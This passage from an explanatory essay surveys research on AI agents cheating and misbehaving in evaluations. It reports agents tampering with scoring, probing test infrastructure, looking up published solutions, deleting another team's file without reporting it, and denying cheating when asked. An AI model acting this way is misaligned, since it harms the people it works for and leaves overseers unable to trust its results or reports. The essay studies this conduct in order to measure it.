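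But the good behaviour also depended oddly on details. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much less when the AI in the scenario was named Claude than when it had another name. Kutasov and colleagues also report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored zero on their misbehaviour tests, but say that their methods can't rule out situations in which it would choose to take catastrophic action. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey added that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since the May experiments show that some training carries over well and Lindsey describes what often happens.

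Models also differ greatly in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that cheating includes tampering with the scoring, pursuing a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. One agent, asked to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared, deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

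| Model | Share of runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest. An operator can reduce the harm that gets through as much by choosing a model with better dispositions as by adding an excellent check. If one model does harm a tenth as often as another, and the checks miss the same share of harm from both, a tenth as much harm gets through. Adding a check that catches 90 per cent of what the others miss would have the same effect. However, the checks may miss a larger share of the better model's harm, since the harm it still does could be harder to detect.

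These rates are averages over 25 scenarios, which can hide a serious weakness. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the others would score 4 per cent, the same as a model that cheated in 4 per cent of runs in every scenario. An operator whose task resembled that one scenario would have a much bigger problem with the first model. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, which partly addresses Cotra's worry about gaming. But it can count only the cheating it recognises, and cheating on agent tasks is at best a rough guide to how carefully a model gives medical advice.

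How much misbehaviour researchers find also depends on how closely they look. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and examined all 1,518 runs individually. Without any instruction against cheating, models cheated in 37.1 per cent of apparently successful runs, for instance by searching the internet for a published solution. An earlier study found cheating in 3.4 per cent of successful runs, although differences in the models and test conditions may explain part of the gap.

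The overall cheating rate fell from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent when the models were told not to cheat, given a list of forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant failure. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating under the strictest instructions, and four cheated more when told not to. The remaining cheating also shifted from searching the web towards probing the test's infrastructure.

Asking a model whether it has cheated is no substitute for checking. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the five leading models AISI tested on cyber tasks all cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked.
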